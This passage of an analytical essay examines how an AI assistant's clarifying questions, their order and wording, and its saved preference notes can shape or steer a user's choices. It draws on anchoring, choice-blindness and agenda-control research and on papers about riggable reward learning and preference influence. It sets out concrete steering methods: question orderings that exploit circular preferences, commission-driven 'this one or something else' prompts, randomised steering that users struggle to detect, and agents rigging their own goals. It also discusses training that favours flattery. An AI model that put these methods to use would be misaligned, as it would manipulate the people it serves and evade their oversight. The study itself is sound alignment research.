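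Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose a student would pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for the ordinary wine and between $10 and $50 for the rare one, and their number is 25. The range doesn't settle whether to buy the ordinary bottle at $25, but the student has to answer. If they say yes, they will go on to price both bottles above $25, because the rare wine must be worth more than the ordinary one. A student with the same ranges who said no would price the ordinary wine below $25. Each student ends up with a consistent set of answers that didn't exist before the question.

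The other five experiments used unpleasant sensations that people could sample first, so they knew what they were pricing. In one, 132 people listened to a high-pitched tone. Most were then asked whether they would hear it again for a set payment, which was 10 cents for some and 50 cents for others. They next named the lowest payment they would accept for tones of different lengths. The average was 40 cents after the 10-cent question and 60 cents after the 50-cent one. Both groups asked for more money for longer tones, but the gap between them did not close over nine rounds. It also persisted in an auction, where bids converged within each group but not between the groups.

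The order of the questions also mattered. In an experiment with 90 students, some priced a short tone, then a 300-second one, then a long one, while the rest priced them in the reverse order. Those who started with the short tone wanted $5.56 for the 300-second one, and those who started with the long tone wanted $3.65. Each group began with a price influenced by its own random number, then raised it for longer tones or lowered it for shorter ones. An assistant that asks about a modest hotel first and then better ones could get higher figures for the same room than one that starts with a luxury hotel.

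The first number students considered also affected their prices more than later numbers did. Another 44 students considered payments of 10, 50 and 90 cents for three different sounds, in rising or falling order. For the last sound, the rising group asked for 45 cents on average, even though they had just considered 90 cents, while the falling group asked for 63 cents after just considering 10.

The anchors did not change how students ranked the tone against other nuisances, such as missing a bus, or whether they would rather hear it than have a finger squeezed in a vice. An arbitrary answer about nightly rates might therefore influence later answers about rates without affecting whether the principal would give up the near hotel for a direct flight. But Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec's *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value* reports three further studies indicating that people sometimes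 have no prior sense of whether an experience is good or bad, even after sampling it.

More generally, consistency is weak evidence that someone has discovered a preference, because orderly choices can arise in other ways. The economist Gary Becker pointed out in 1962 that even shoppers who picked at random from what they could afford would buy less of a product, on average, when its price rose. Similarly, someone who remembers all their earlier choices and avoids contradicting them will look just like someone who consults a fixed ranking.

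### Later tests of anchoring

The social security result has not held up well as evidence that random numbers affect how people value goods. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the procedure and found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries, according to their abstract as quoted by Collins in *Replicating anchoring effects*. In *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020) had 316 people in Amsterdam roll a ten-sided die twice to produce a price. Participants said whether they would sell a bottle of wine for that price, then named their lowest selling price. People with high rolls asked for €6.07 on average and people with low rolls for €5.79, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

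Ioannidis and colleagues then compared 19 earlier and current studies that used real payments. Anchors had no effect when people clearly knew that the number was random, although only a few studies met this condition. When the number was informative, or people might have thought it was, the effect was sizeable, and larger for unfamiliar goods. In one older study, about a third of participants thought that even social security digits were informative. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) covers 53 studies and also describes strong early results followed by weaker and less consistent ones. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) reports that anchoring is robust when people estimate facts, but that results for preferences have been inconsistent.

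These findings undercut Weber and Johnson's confidence that arbitrary anchors survive incentives and experience. They are less reassuring about assistants, because a price in an assistant's question doesn't look random. A principal who reads "Is $250 a night all right?" will take the figure as a hint about what hotels cost, even if the assistant chose it for no particular reason. Ioannidis and colleagues would call this gullibility about information, not a flaw in how people form preferences. Under both explanations, the principal gives the same answer and may stick to it.

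### Preferences that fade after the decision

Some of the preferences people construct while deciding disappear soon afterwards. For *The Transience of Constructed Preferences* (2008), Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues asked 28 students to rate features of jobs, such as a private office, before telling them which jobs were on offer. The students then chose between two imaginary jobs. One paid $40,800 and had generous holidays, but had a cubicle and a 35-minute commute. The other paid $39,400 and had little holiday, but had a private office and an 18-minute commute.

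Right after choosing, the students liked the good features of their chosen job more than they had at the start and minded its bad features less. A week later, these ratings were back to about their starting levels. Their ratings of how much each feature mattered recovered less fully. On a scale from 0 to 8, they rated the importance of the features that counted against their choice at an average of 5.7 beforehand, 4.6 when they decided and 4.8 a week later.

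A second experiment, with 82 students and two job choices, shortened the delay to about 15 minutes. The ratings had already returned to their starting level in three of the four groups, but not in the group that had accepted the cubicle and the long commute for the higher salary.

The shifts strengthened the students' existing leanings and did not reverse them. Their answers therefore partly reflected what they had wanted earlier, but overstated how clearly they wanted it. If the same happens with hotels, a principal who wavers and then says "the near one" will be surest of it at about the moment they answer. Asking "Are you sure?" ten seconds later would mostly measure the temporary boost. Simon and colleagues suggest that regret may follow once the boost wears off and the chosen option has only its original, modest advantage.

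The researchers also see a benefit in the fading, since a person who has made one hard decision can approach the next one freely. But the jobs were imaginary, and before the final ratings the researchers told the students that both companies had moved out of state, so the students had little reason to keep thinking about their choice. Someone who waits for a tram every morning of the conference has more reason to keep thinking about theirs.

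The fading is compatible with the prices that persisted in the experiments on unpleasant sounds. Those participants named all their prices in one short session and could remember what they had said, and a person can keep to a remembered figure after the feelings that supported it have gone.

### What makes preferences settle

*Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999) studied how people's preferences become stable. In the experiment, 84 students chose between unpleasant noises that differed in loudness, length and the points they earned, which counted towards the students' pay. Some students began with hard choices, such as a louder noise for more points or a quieter one for fewer. Others began with easy choices, in which the noises were equally loud and long but one earned fewer points. Two more groups began by only reading about the noises or listening to them. All the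 students then made 45 hard choices and rated the noises.

Participants who began with easy choices felt surer of their later preferences than those who began with hard ones. But they were no more consistent, and Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that they were less consistent. That conclusion is tentative, because the total number of conflicts between choices and final ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. It is safer to conclude that easy choices can make people confident about trade-offs they have not yet faced.

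In a later study, 39 students made 12 choices from varying sets of three microwave ovens, then rated all the ovens. The share of choices that conflicted with their ratings fell from 60% in the first half to 49% in the second, and the students decided faster. Practice evidently helped, but random choices would conflict with the ratings about two-thirds of the time, so even the later choices were far from reflecting a settled ranking.

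Designers of assistants usually want questions to be quick and painless, but these results suggest that easy questions can leave the principal's preferences unsettled. Suppose the assistant asks whether the principal would like the $190 hotel or a similar one on the same tram line at $210. The principal immediately picks the cheaper one and feels that they know what they want, though they haven't compared money with time. The question about the near hotel is harder to answer, but repeated questions of that kind are the ones that would help their preferences settle.

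Even settled preferences can change. Hoeffler and Ariely distinguish people who become surer of a trade-off from people whose tastes change, such as beer drinkers who start with sweet, light beers and come to prefer bitter ones.

### Defending a choice one never made

In experiments on choice blindness, people fail to notice that they have received something other than what they chose. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People missed most of the swaps and readily gave reasons, sometimes mentioning a feature that only the rejected face had.

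The false choice can also influence later ones. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2014), Johansson and colleagues let people choose from the same pairs of faces again, and found that they picked the face they had first rejected more often if the experimenter had passed it off as their choice. Thomas Strandberg and colleagues similarly altered people's answers to a political survey in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018). They report that people's views moved towards the altered answers and that some of this change remained a week later.

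Here, believing they had chosen something and giving reasons for it was enough to change what people preferred. An assistant could produce the same situation by accident. Suppose the principal writes "somewhere handy, but not silly money", and the assistant replies, "Since you'd rather be near the venue than save money, I've booked the hotel across the street." The principal never stated that preference, but they may still accept the summary, explain to a colleague why being close matters, and ask for a nearby hotel next time. Someone with a bad knee or a strict travel budget would be more likely to object to a wrong summary.

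### Showing people their own inconsistencies

Explaining an inconsistency to people was not enough to remove it in Slovic and Tversky's *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974). The axiom, also called independence, requires people to ignore whatever two options have in common when choosing between them. Allais-type choices break it. Slovic and Tversky gave people written arguments for and against the axiom and then let them choose again. Most kept their original choices, including choices that broke the axiom.

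Later experiments found more willingness to revise. In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck first let people say which of several standard rules they wanted their decisions to follow, with real money at stake. Many people wanted to follow the rules but broke them when choosing between lotteries. When they saw the conflict, they changed their choices to fit the rule more often than they gave up the rule. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (2020), Daniel Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball ran a similar experiment with students' imaginary retirement investments, breaking each conflict into simple steps before asking the students to reconsider. On average, the revised choices fitted all the rules better except one connected with regret.

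The different procedures may explain some of the disagreement. Slovic and Tversky's participants read arguments for and against the axiom, while Nielsen and Rehbeck's had already endorsed the rules and might have felt bound by them. Still, the two later experiments are the best evidence for Herd's hope that people can sort out a confused trade-off when asked. They suggest that some inconsistent choices are mistakes by people's own standards, and that people will correct these mistakes once they see them.

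An ordinary clarifying question doesn't show the principal any conflict, because the assistant asks about one choice and accepts the answer. To reveal a conflict, the assistant would have to ask about the same choice in two ways, notice that the answers disagree and tell the principal.

Consistency also doesn't determine which of two conflicting answers should change. A principal who picks the near hotel at $120 more a night but values being near at only $70 can switch to the cheap hotel or decide that being near is worth at least $120 after all. Kahneman's informal trials, described earlier, suggest that people sometimes find one answer truer and sometimes find neither truer. When neither is, the assistant's description of the conflict may determine the outcome, just as the wording of the original question could have.

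### Stored answers

An assistant with a memory can save an answer and apply it to later bookings, so the principal doesn't have to answer the same question before every trip. This works well when the answer is a detail the principal forgot to mention. For example, the note "Has a bad knee and needs to be within a short walk" will remain a good guide until the knee heals.

Suppose instead that an undecided principal picked the near hotel, and the assistant saves "prefers hotels near the venue, even if they cost more". The principal agreed only to pay an extra $120 a night on one trip, but the note covers every trip and any price difference. If they travel to a three-night conference every month and the price gap stays the same, following the note will cost them an extra $4,320 a year. The bookings will be consistent, so they will look like the result of a firm preference. In the experiments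 with wine and unpleasant sounds, participants remembered and followed the precedent themselves, whereas here the assistant does both for the principal.

Saving the answer also interferes with processes that would otherwise correct it. The students in the job experiments largely returned to their earlier ratings within a week, so a principal who considered the hotel question again might weigh it differently. The note preserves the preference as it was at its strongest. Reusing the note also leaves the principal with fewer hard choices, which Hoeffler and Ariely found help people settle their preferences. If the assistant reminds the principal of the note from time to time ("as you like to stay close to the venue"), they may come to believe it, as the people in the choice-blindness experiments did.

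If the principal's preferences are circular, saved answers can hide that too. An assistant that has learned from two separate questions that they prefer hotel A to B and B to C will probably infer that they prefer A to C, and never ask. The inference saves a question, but it is wrong for a principal with circular preferences, who prefers C to A. If their preferences reverse depending on how the question is framed, a saved note can hide that by leaving out the question. "Prefers the near hotel" doesn't record that the assistant had just asked about walking to the venue, so nobody can later tell that a question about savings might have produced the opposite note.

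A stored preference can also keep people from noticing that circumstances have changed. Ariely and colleagues argue that people respond sensibly to price changes they notice, but much less so to price levels. They cite the economist John Rae, who observed in 1834 that a sudden tax on a wine might end its consumption, while a tax that began small and rose slowly would hardly startle anyone. If the near hotel goes from $310 a night to $330 and then $350 while the tram hotel stays at $190, an assistant that relies on its note will keep booking the near one. The principal's original answer didn't cover a gap of $160, and a principal who sees only the confirmation has no reason to compare the two prices.

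## How much control the choice of questions gives

An assistant that saves answers can hide a circle in its principal's preferences without knowing that the circle exists. An assistant that does know can use the circle to decide which hotel the principal ends up with. Suppose three hotels have rooms for the conference:

| Hotel | Price | Location | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | Worst | Middle |
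| B | Middle | Best | Worst |
| C | Worst | Middle | Best |

The principal compares two hotels at a time and picks the one that is better on two of the three counts. A beats B on price and comfort, B beats C on price and location, and C beats A on location and comfort. With two questions in the right order, the assistant can get any of the three:

| First question | Answer | Second question | Hotel booked |
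|---|---|---|---|
| B or C? | B | A or B? | A |
| A or C? | C | B or C? | B |
| A or B? | A | A or C? | C |

The assistant first asks the principal to choose between the two hotels it doesn't favour, then between the winner and the hotel it does favour. The principal answers sincerely each time, and neither question is misleading. But each sequence leaves out the one comparison that the booked hotel would lose. A principal who ends up with A, for example, has never compared it with C.

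The order of the questions gives more control here than wording does. Even in the original disease problem, the wording left more than a fifth of the students in each group unmoved, whereas here the order determines the outcome every time. But this works only if the principal's preferences run in a circle and the assistant knows which way the circle runs. If the principal ranked the hotels consistently, the top one would win every comparison it entered, and the order would make no difference.

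### Circles in individuals and committees

The hotel table has the same pattern as an early experiment on circular preferences. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954), the mathematician Kenneth May described asking 62 college students to compare three imaginary marriage partners, two at a time. One was very intelligent, plain and well off, another was intelligent, very good-looking and poor, and the third was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. Seventeen students had circular preferences, all in the direction expected if they chose the partner with more advantages in each pair. May concluded that in many economic situations no utility function can represent a person's preferences even approximately, because a utility function assigns each option a number, and ranking options by number cannot produce a circular order.

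The experiment can't show that all 17 students held circular preferences. In the whole group, 39 students preferred the first partner to the second, 57 the second to the third, and 33 the third to the first. If every student had answered each question at random with those odds, about 19 would have given the same circular answers. To rule out carelessness, a researcher has to ask each person the same questions repeatedly.

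In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Amos Tversky looked for conditions under which individuals would consistently choose in a circle. He did not address whether preferences are usually circular. He designed his options for people who ignore small differences on one feature and decide by another. A principal might, for instance, take the cheaper of two hotels unless it is more than ten minutes farther from the venue. Suppose the hotels are 0, 8, 16 and 24 minutes away, at $310, $270, $230 and $190 a night. If the assistant starts at the venue and works outwards one hotel at a time, the principal accepts each step, because the next hotel is cheaper and only eight minutes farther, and ends up 24 minutes away. If the assistant works outwards but leaves the nearest hotel until last, the principal chooses the nearest, because the hotel they had reached is 24 minutes farther.

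Researchers still dispute how often people's preferences are really circular. Much of the experimental data also fits people whose rankings are consistent at any one moment but change from time to time. Some recent analyses that use how long people take to choose find circular patterns that neither changeable rankings nor careless errors can explain. Hannu Nurmi argues in *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences* that such choices can make intuitive sense. The principal with the three hotels has a reason for every answer, so pointing out the circle might not persuade them to change any of them.

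A committee's majority preferences can form a cycle even when every member's preferences are consistent. If the three columns of the hotel table are three members' rankings, a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Whoever writes the agenda then has the same power as the assistant. *Agenda Influence and its Implications* (1977) describes how Michael Levine and Charles Plott tried this out in a large flying club they belonged to, which was about to choose its aircraft. They had an opportunity to shape the agenda, so they designed a sequence of votes to produce the fleet they favoured, and the club chose that fleet.

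Their follow-up, *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), explains why the agenda mattered so much. Earlier discussions had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, but members held strong, conflicting opinions about the rest. They were to meet once and decide by majority. They couldn't vote on every pair of fleets, so each vote had to eliminate many fleets at once. Levine and Plott concluded that someone who controls only the agenda can control a group's decision within some range of circumstances, but they did not know how wide that range was.

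An assistant with 60 hotels to choose from is in a similar position. It asks about features such as price or distance rather than about every pair of hotels, and each answer removes a group of them. John Hauser applied the idea of an agenda to individual shoppers in *Agendas and Consumer Choice* (1986). He treated advertising and packaging as ways to change the order in which a shopper narrows down the products, and cautioned that changing the order may or may not change what the shopper buys.

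### Steering someone who doesn't know the options

When a question covers groups of options, an assistant can steer even a user whose preferences are coherent. *Controlling the Conversation* (Banchio, Liu and Perlroth, 2026) shows this with a simple mathematical model. Each of n items has a fixed value to the user, who doesn't yet know the items. At each turn, the assistant divides the remaining items into groups, and the user learns the average value of each group and picks the group with the highest average. This continues until one item remains.

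Suppose the principal would value four hotels at 10, 6, 2 and 2. The assistant asks about the hotel worth 6: "Would you like this one, or something else?" The other three average (10 + 2 + 2) / 3, or about 4.67, so the principal takes the hotel worth 6 and never learns about the one worth 10. If the assistant had asked about the hotel worth 10, the principal would have compared it with an average of about 3.33 and taken it. Both questions are truthful and have the same form.

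The assistant can't get the user to choose either hotel worth 2. However it divides a group of items, at least one part has an average as high as the whole group's. The user always picks the part with the highest average, so the average never falls from one question to the next. The final item must therefore be worth at least the average of all the items, which is 5 here. The assistant can lead the user to any item that meets this condition, and if it knows the user's values, it needs only one question of the form "this one, or something else?"

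This also limits how much the principal can lose. A hotel that wins such a comparison is worth at least the average of the others. With four hotels, that average is at least a third of the best one's value, even if the remaining two are worthless. With ten hotels, it is at least a ninth, so the principal can lose much more from steering when the list is long.

The principal is also unlikely to notice. Banchio and colleagues prove that the principal never regrets an earlier answer, meaning they never find that every remaining option is worse than the average of a group they turned down. In the example, the principal turned down a group that averaged 4.67 and got a hotel worth 6. They would have to look at the individual options in that group to discover the loss.

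An assistant that doesn't know what the user values has much less control. Suppose hotels 1, 2 and 3 each pay the assistant's owner a $30 commission, and hotel 4 pays $1. The user would value the hotels at 0, 4, 0 and 9. The assistant can't tell which of the first three the user would accept, and starts with hotel 1. The user prefers "something else", because the other three hotels average 4.33. Hotels 2 and 3 are both below that average, so the user would reject them too, and the owner can only earn the $1 commission from hotel 4. If the assistant had started with hotel 2, the user would have compared its value of 4 with the others' average of 3 and accepted, and the owner would have earned $30.

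For any fixed order of suggestions, some set of values will defeat it. The assistant can avoid this weakness by picking its first suggestion at random. If it starts with each of the three $30 hotels a third of the time, and at least one of them is within reach, it can expect at least (30 + 1 + 1) / 3, or about $10.67. That is about 36% of the $30 it could earn if it knew the user's values. If none of the three is within reach, it earns $1, but it could not have earned more even with that knowledge. As the lowest commission approaches zero, the guaranteed share falls towards a third. In general, an assistant that knows nothing about the user's values can guarantee 1/(n − 1) of the best payoff that steering could achieve, and no method of asking guarantees more in every case.

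This bound describes the worst case. An assistant that has booked trips for the same person for a year knows much about their values, so it is closer to the assistant that needs only one question. What it remembers makes it better both at finding what the person would like and at steering them. The model covers only complete knowledge and complete ignorance, and the cases in between are left to future work.

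In his article for Bocconi University, Banchio compares an assistant that keeps to one order with a waiter who always recommends the most expensive dish first. Some customers follow his advice and others learn to ignore him. Banchio's conclusion for regulation is that a fully transparent and therefore predictable algorithm is also fragile. The same result is less comfortable for principals, because the best steering varies from one conversation to the next, and someone who sees only their own conversations will find it hard to tell steering from ordinary variety.

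Two changes to the model show that the assistant's control depends on whether it can leave items out and whether the user can go elsewhere. If it can omit items the user doesn't know about, and the user won't go elsewhere, it offers the most profitable item and the user takes it. If the user can leave, steering becomes riskier. A user who would book elsewhere rather than accept anything worth less than 7 will reject "the hotel worth 6, or something else", and the owner then earns nothing. An assistant that doesn't know this threshold does best by sometimes showing longer lists, in which every item has some chance of appearing.

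Claude's question tool offers two to four options, so it can present only a few of 60 hotels. The required "Other" choice lets the principal type a different answer, but it helps most if they know enough to write one. Someone who has never heard of the hotel worth 10 can't ask for it by name, though they can still ask what else there is.

The model leaves out such requests. Its users learn averages without effort, think only one step ahead and never ask what "something else" includes. Banchio and colleagues call the paper a theoretical exercise and don't claim that anyone should put its methods into practice. They did much of the work while all three were at Google Research. They note that an assistant's separate objective could be safety or a balanced range of sources as well as profit. The experiments on steering by chatbots, described earlier, don't test the model's central claim that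 questions alone can be enough to steer users.

The principal in this model has fixed and consistent values and lacks only information. A full list of the four hotels with honest descriptions would therefore end the assistant's control over the principal's choice. The same list would do little for a principal with circular preferences, who would still prefer another hotel to whichever one they picked.

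### When asking changes the assistant's own goal

Unlike Banchio's assistant, whose goal differs from the user's, Herd's assistant has the goal of doing what its principal means. It may still favour some questions over others if that goal depends on answers it hasn't yet received. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) examines agents that learn their goal while pursuing it. The goal is given by a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, and the agent tries to score well by whichever reward function it ends up with.

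Their example is a child who asks a parent which career to follow and accepts the answer as final. Success as a banker is easy and scores 10, while success as a doctor is hard and scores 1. How much the child can affect the outcome depends on what the child expects the parents to say:

| What the child expects | What choosing a parent can do | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but the child doesn't know on which career | Nothing | Uninfluenceable |
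| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | Change the answer when they disagree, but not the odds | Influenceable but unriggable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Decide the career | Riggable |

In uninfluenceable learning, the right goal depends only on facts about the world, and asking is a way to find them out. If μ stands for those facts and h for the whole history of questions and answers, the probability of each reward function R is

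P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

The sum runs over every possible μ. This is the reporting view again. Unriggability is a weaker condition. Let π be the agent's way of choosing questions and e(h) the average of the reward functions it might hold after history h, weighted by their probabilities. The learning is unriggable if

Σ P(h | π) × e(h)

is the same for every π, so that no way of asking shifts the expected goal. The full definition also requires this partway through a conversation.

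The weaker condition still allows manipulation. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent that will be assigned a side in a chess game by coin toss and should try to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals so that it scores when its own side loses. The chance that its goal is "white wins" remains one in two, but the agent will make the swap because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

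If the principal has a bad knee, the assistant's learning is uninfluenceable, at least on the question of distance. But an undecided principal would say yes if asked about walking to the venue, and also if asked about saving $120 a night. An assistant that knows this can choose its own goal by choosing which question to ask, as the child does by choosing which parent to ask. If rooms at the near hotel are hard to get, asking about the $120 will give the assistant a goal that is easier to achieve.

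Riggability depends partly on what the agent expects. An assistant that can't predict how its wording affects answers may influence its principal, but it can't aim that influence. If it learns to predict the effect, it can steer the same principal under the same instruction. Pilli and Nallur found that language models reproduce human framing effects in their predictions, which suggests that assistants already have some of this knowledge.

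To see what such agents would do, Armstrong and colleagues trained simple ones on a small grid. One square held money, which scores 10 for a banker, and another a stethoscope, which scores 1 for a doctor. Each step cost 0.1. The father stood next to the starting square and the mother two squares away on the other side. The researchers took the mother's answer as the correct one and found several kinds of bad behaviour:

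- When the mother was certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent walked to the mother and back before it collected the money. It could foresee her answer, but its goal became "banker" only once she had given it. The detour cut its score from 9.9 to 9.5.
- When both were certain to say "doctor", the agent asked neither. Without an answer its goal remained half banker and half doctor, so it took the money for a nominal score of 4.9. By the correct goal it scored −0.1, when it could have had 0.9.
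- When either parent might say either thing, the agent asked the father because he was nearer. By its own reckoning it scored 5.2, but by the mother's standard only 2.45.

An assistant that books hotels might similarly ask "You'd be happy to save some money, wouldn't you?" when it already knows the answer, because a yes on record makes the cheap hotel a correct booking. It might also avoid asking whether the principal needs step-free access, because a yes would rule out most of the rooms. Counting the assistant's questions would not reveal either problem, since the first adds a question and the second omits one.

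An agent that can rig its goal may even choose an action that loses reward under every possible goal. If the child loses a point under both reward functions by asking the mother, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 available to a doctor. An assistant might similarly keep asking its principal tiresome questions that seem to help nobody.

These results are about small artificial agents that know either exactly how each parent will answer or the probability of each answer. They show what follows if a system fully pursues a goal that it can affect by asking questions, but they don't show whether today's assistants pursue any goal that consistently.

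The proposed remedy is to tie the goal to something the agent can't affect. Armstrong and colleagues describe an instruction to maximize the reward that someone would have written in an envelope an hour from now if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but it can't learn from that message what the person would have written. For bookings, the assistant could aim at the answer the principal would have given to one standard question. That works well for a principal who already has a preference. For an undecided one, the goal depends on the question, since a question about walking would set a different goal from one about savings. The remedy then moves the choice of goal from the assistant to the developer, who picks the standard question.

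Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can change a learning process while it is running, it will almost certainly be riggable. This is a problem for proposals like Herd's, in which the assistant takes new instructions at any time. Herd counts the ability to correct the assistant as a main attraction.

### Having influence, having an incentive, and intending to use it

In the earlier examples, the agent changes its own goal by choosing whom or what to ask. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) instead models changes in the person. Each action can alter both the state of the world and θ, which stands for the person's preferences, beliefs and moods.

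A system influences a person if the person's θ would probably develop differently with it than without it. Formally, a policy π has influence if the distribution P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) differs from the distribution when the system does nothing. A system has an incentive to influence if every policy that scores highest on its objective influences the person.

Influence in this sense is common and often harmless. Even a fair question influences a principal if it leads them to work out what they want. An assistant that picks at random between the walking and savings questions also has influence, but it has no reason to prefer either result. Its effects will vary between principals, with no overall direction.

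An assistant could have an incentive to steer people without planning to. Suppose its developer tests thousands of wordings and keeps those after which people most often accept the booking. Those wordings may lead undecided people towards easy bookings, though neither the developer nor the assistant chose them for that reason. The definitions used by Carroll and colleagues fit this case because they concern what the objective rewards, not what the assistant plans. The assistant intends to steer only if it picks a question because of the answer it expects to get.

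Whether an assistant steers on purpose affects how someone might detect the steering. If it does, its reasoning may contain the plan, and an inspector who can read that reasoning might find it. If training merely favoured certain wordings, there is no plan to find, so the developer would have to compare the answers that different wordings produce. An assistant that steers on purpose might also adapt when someone introduces a check, whereas a habit from training would probably stay the same until the developer trains it away.

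Whether an incentive exists depends on whose preferences the developer uses to score the outcome. Suppose a principal initially values the near hotel at 6 and the cheap one at 5. Talking about walking would raise the near hotel to 7, and talking about savings would raise the cheap one to 8:

| What the assistant does | Score by initial preferences | Score by final preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Books the near hotel without asking | 6 | 6 |
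| Asks about walking, books the near hotel | 6 | 7 |
| Asks about savings, books the cheap hotel | 5 | 8 |

If the developer scores the assistant by the principal's final preferences, the assistant scores highest by talking the principal into the hotel they originally liked less. This is true even if no one profits from the cheap hotel. Scoring by initial preferences removes this incentive, but it gives no credit when a person learns something and sensibly changes their mind, and Carroll and colleagues show that it can lead a system to keep people's preferences as they were. It also requires numbers for the first column, which a principal who has never weighed price against distance can't supply. That leaves only the preferences that the question helped to form.

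Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of scoring and find a flaw in each. Some reward influence that people would object to, and others are so cautious that the system may do best by doing nothing. One of the cautious ones allows influence only if the result is at least as good as inaction under every set of preferences the person could come to have. It then looks for a policy that can't be made better under one set of preferences without becoming worse under another. This rule is not cautious enough for the undecided principal. If inaction would leave them without a room, either hotel is an improvement for both the version of them that wants to walk and the version that wants to save. Each hotel is also the best one for one of the versions, so the rule permits the assistant to steer them towards either.

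### Training on approval

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's outputs and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Carroll and colleagues argue that this resembles scoring by final preferences, because people judge an output after it has had its effect on them. Unless developers take special measures, a model can score well by flattering the people who judge it, sounding authoritative or hiding information. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why chatbots tend to agree with their users.

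The comparison fits clarifying questions only loosely. The people who rate outputs are usually not the principal, and they often judge a single reply, so they may never see the hotel that a question led to. A developer who rewards whole conversations comes closer to the problem. *CollabLLM*, for example, trains assistants for longer collaboration. This addresses a weakness in assistants that look only one reply ahead, but it also gives a system more ways to benefit from changing the person.

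Rewarding an assistant when users accept its recommendations is particularly risky. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people accepted faulty recommendations more often after answering questions. If a developer counted acceptance as success, training would reward the assistant for asking questions even when its recommendation was wrong. CIGAsk avoids this by using fixed correct answers, so a question that changed the user's goal would earn no extra reward. However, the method works only where a correct answer exists.

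Looking further ahead can, among other effects, give a system a reason to change what people want. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a recommendation system can show conspiracy theories to Bob. He scores the first showing at −100, but it changes his preferences so that he scores each later one at +100. A system that adds up the scores Bob gives at the time of each showing breaks even after two showings and comes out ahead after three. Similarly, an assistant that considers only tonight's booking may gain nothing from changing what its user wants, while one that expects to book a trip every month could find it worthwhile to annoy the user once with a leading question if that makes them easier to satisfy afterward.

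Having the system look less far ahead doesn't reliably solve the problem, because the system can then miss harm that its influence causes later. Clickbait gets a click now and disappoints the user later, so a system that counts only the next click will keep showing it. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. Similarly, a leading question might produce a quick booking and then a bad week at the hotel. A system with a longer horizon could take the bad week into account if the principal complained about the hotel and the system learned of the complaint.

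### Commercial motives

A company that earns commission on bookings gains if its assistant's questions lead people to hotels that pay higher commissions. A company that sells advertising may gain from longer conversations, and Banchio asks whether it would want to help people reach the right choice or keep them talking. An extra question about breakfast could prolong the conversation while making the assistant look diligent. A company that sells subscriptions needs customers to renew, so it gains from good bookings if customers can recognise them. Otherwise it gains from leaving customers satisfied, which brings back the problem with approval.

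A company's motive can affect its assistant's questions only through some channel, such as an instruction to favour certain hotels or training that counts revenue as success. The list of options can also serve that motive. If a booking partner supplies only hotels that pay commission, the assistant can ask fair questions about them and still produce the result the company wants. Someone inspecting the assistant's training would find no incentive to steer, because the steering happened in the selection of hotels, before the first question.

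Outsiders could test for commercial influence without seeing inside the assistant. If the company varied at random which hotels paid commission, and nothing else about the hotels or principals changed, an assistant unaffected by commission would ask the same questions and give the same lists on average. If the assistant asked about savings more often when the cheap hotel paid more commission, the commission would have to be the cause. Principals' ability to go elsewhere also limits what a company can get away with, as in the model of Banchio and colleagues. But it protects only those who know roughly what they could find elsewhere, and many people use an assistant so that they don't have to look.

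## When an intention formed in answering is still the person's own

A friend asks someone, "Are you coming on Saturday?" The person hasn't thought about it yet, considers the question and says yes. They now intend to go, and wouldn't if the friend hadn't asked, but nobody would say that the friend controls their plans. The best reply to the objection starts from cases like this. People often settle what they intend only when someone asks, so one can accept Premises 1 to 4 and still deny that anything is wrong with the result.

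### Making up one's mind in answer to a question

In *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear*, Richard Moran (2004) defends an account of self-knowledge that supports this reply. If someone asks whether you believe your neighbours own a dog, you think about the neighbours rather than search your mind for the belief. Moran calls this transparency, meaning that people answer a question about their own minds by answering a question about the world. They are entitled to do so as long as their view of the reasons determines what they believe. He treats intention the same way. Deliberation aims "to fix one's belief or intention", and someone who reaches a conclusion doesn't then have to find out whether it is theirs.

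A person can settle their plans by answering a question about them. When an assistant asks an undecided user "Which hotel would you like?", it is normal for the user to think about trams and prices instead of looking for a stored preference. Much of what psychologists call preference construction may just be this kind of deliberation.

Moran thinks that most attitudes don't come from explicit deliberation, and that the capacity to settle one's mind by reasoning is "partial, fragile, and imperfect". Sometimes the reasoning is only "a well-meaning story I tell myself". His account leaves open the hardest case, the principal who says yes to walking but would also have said yes to saving $120 a night, and has a good reason for either answer. Their own reasons determine what they say, as Moran requires, but the assistant's question determined which reasons they thought about.

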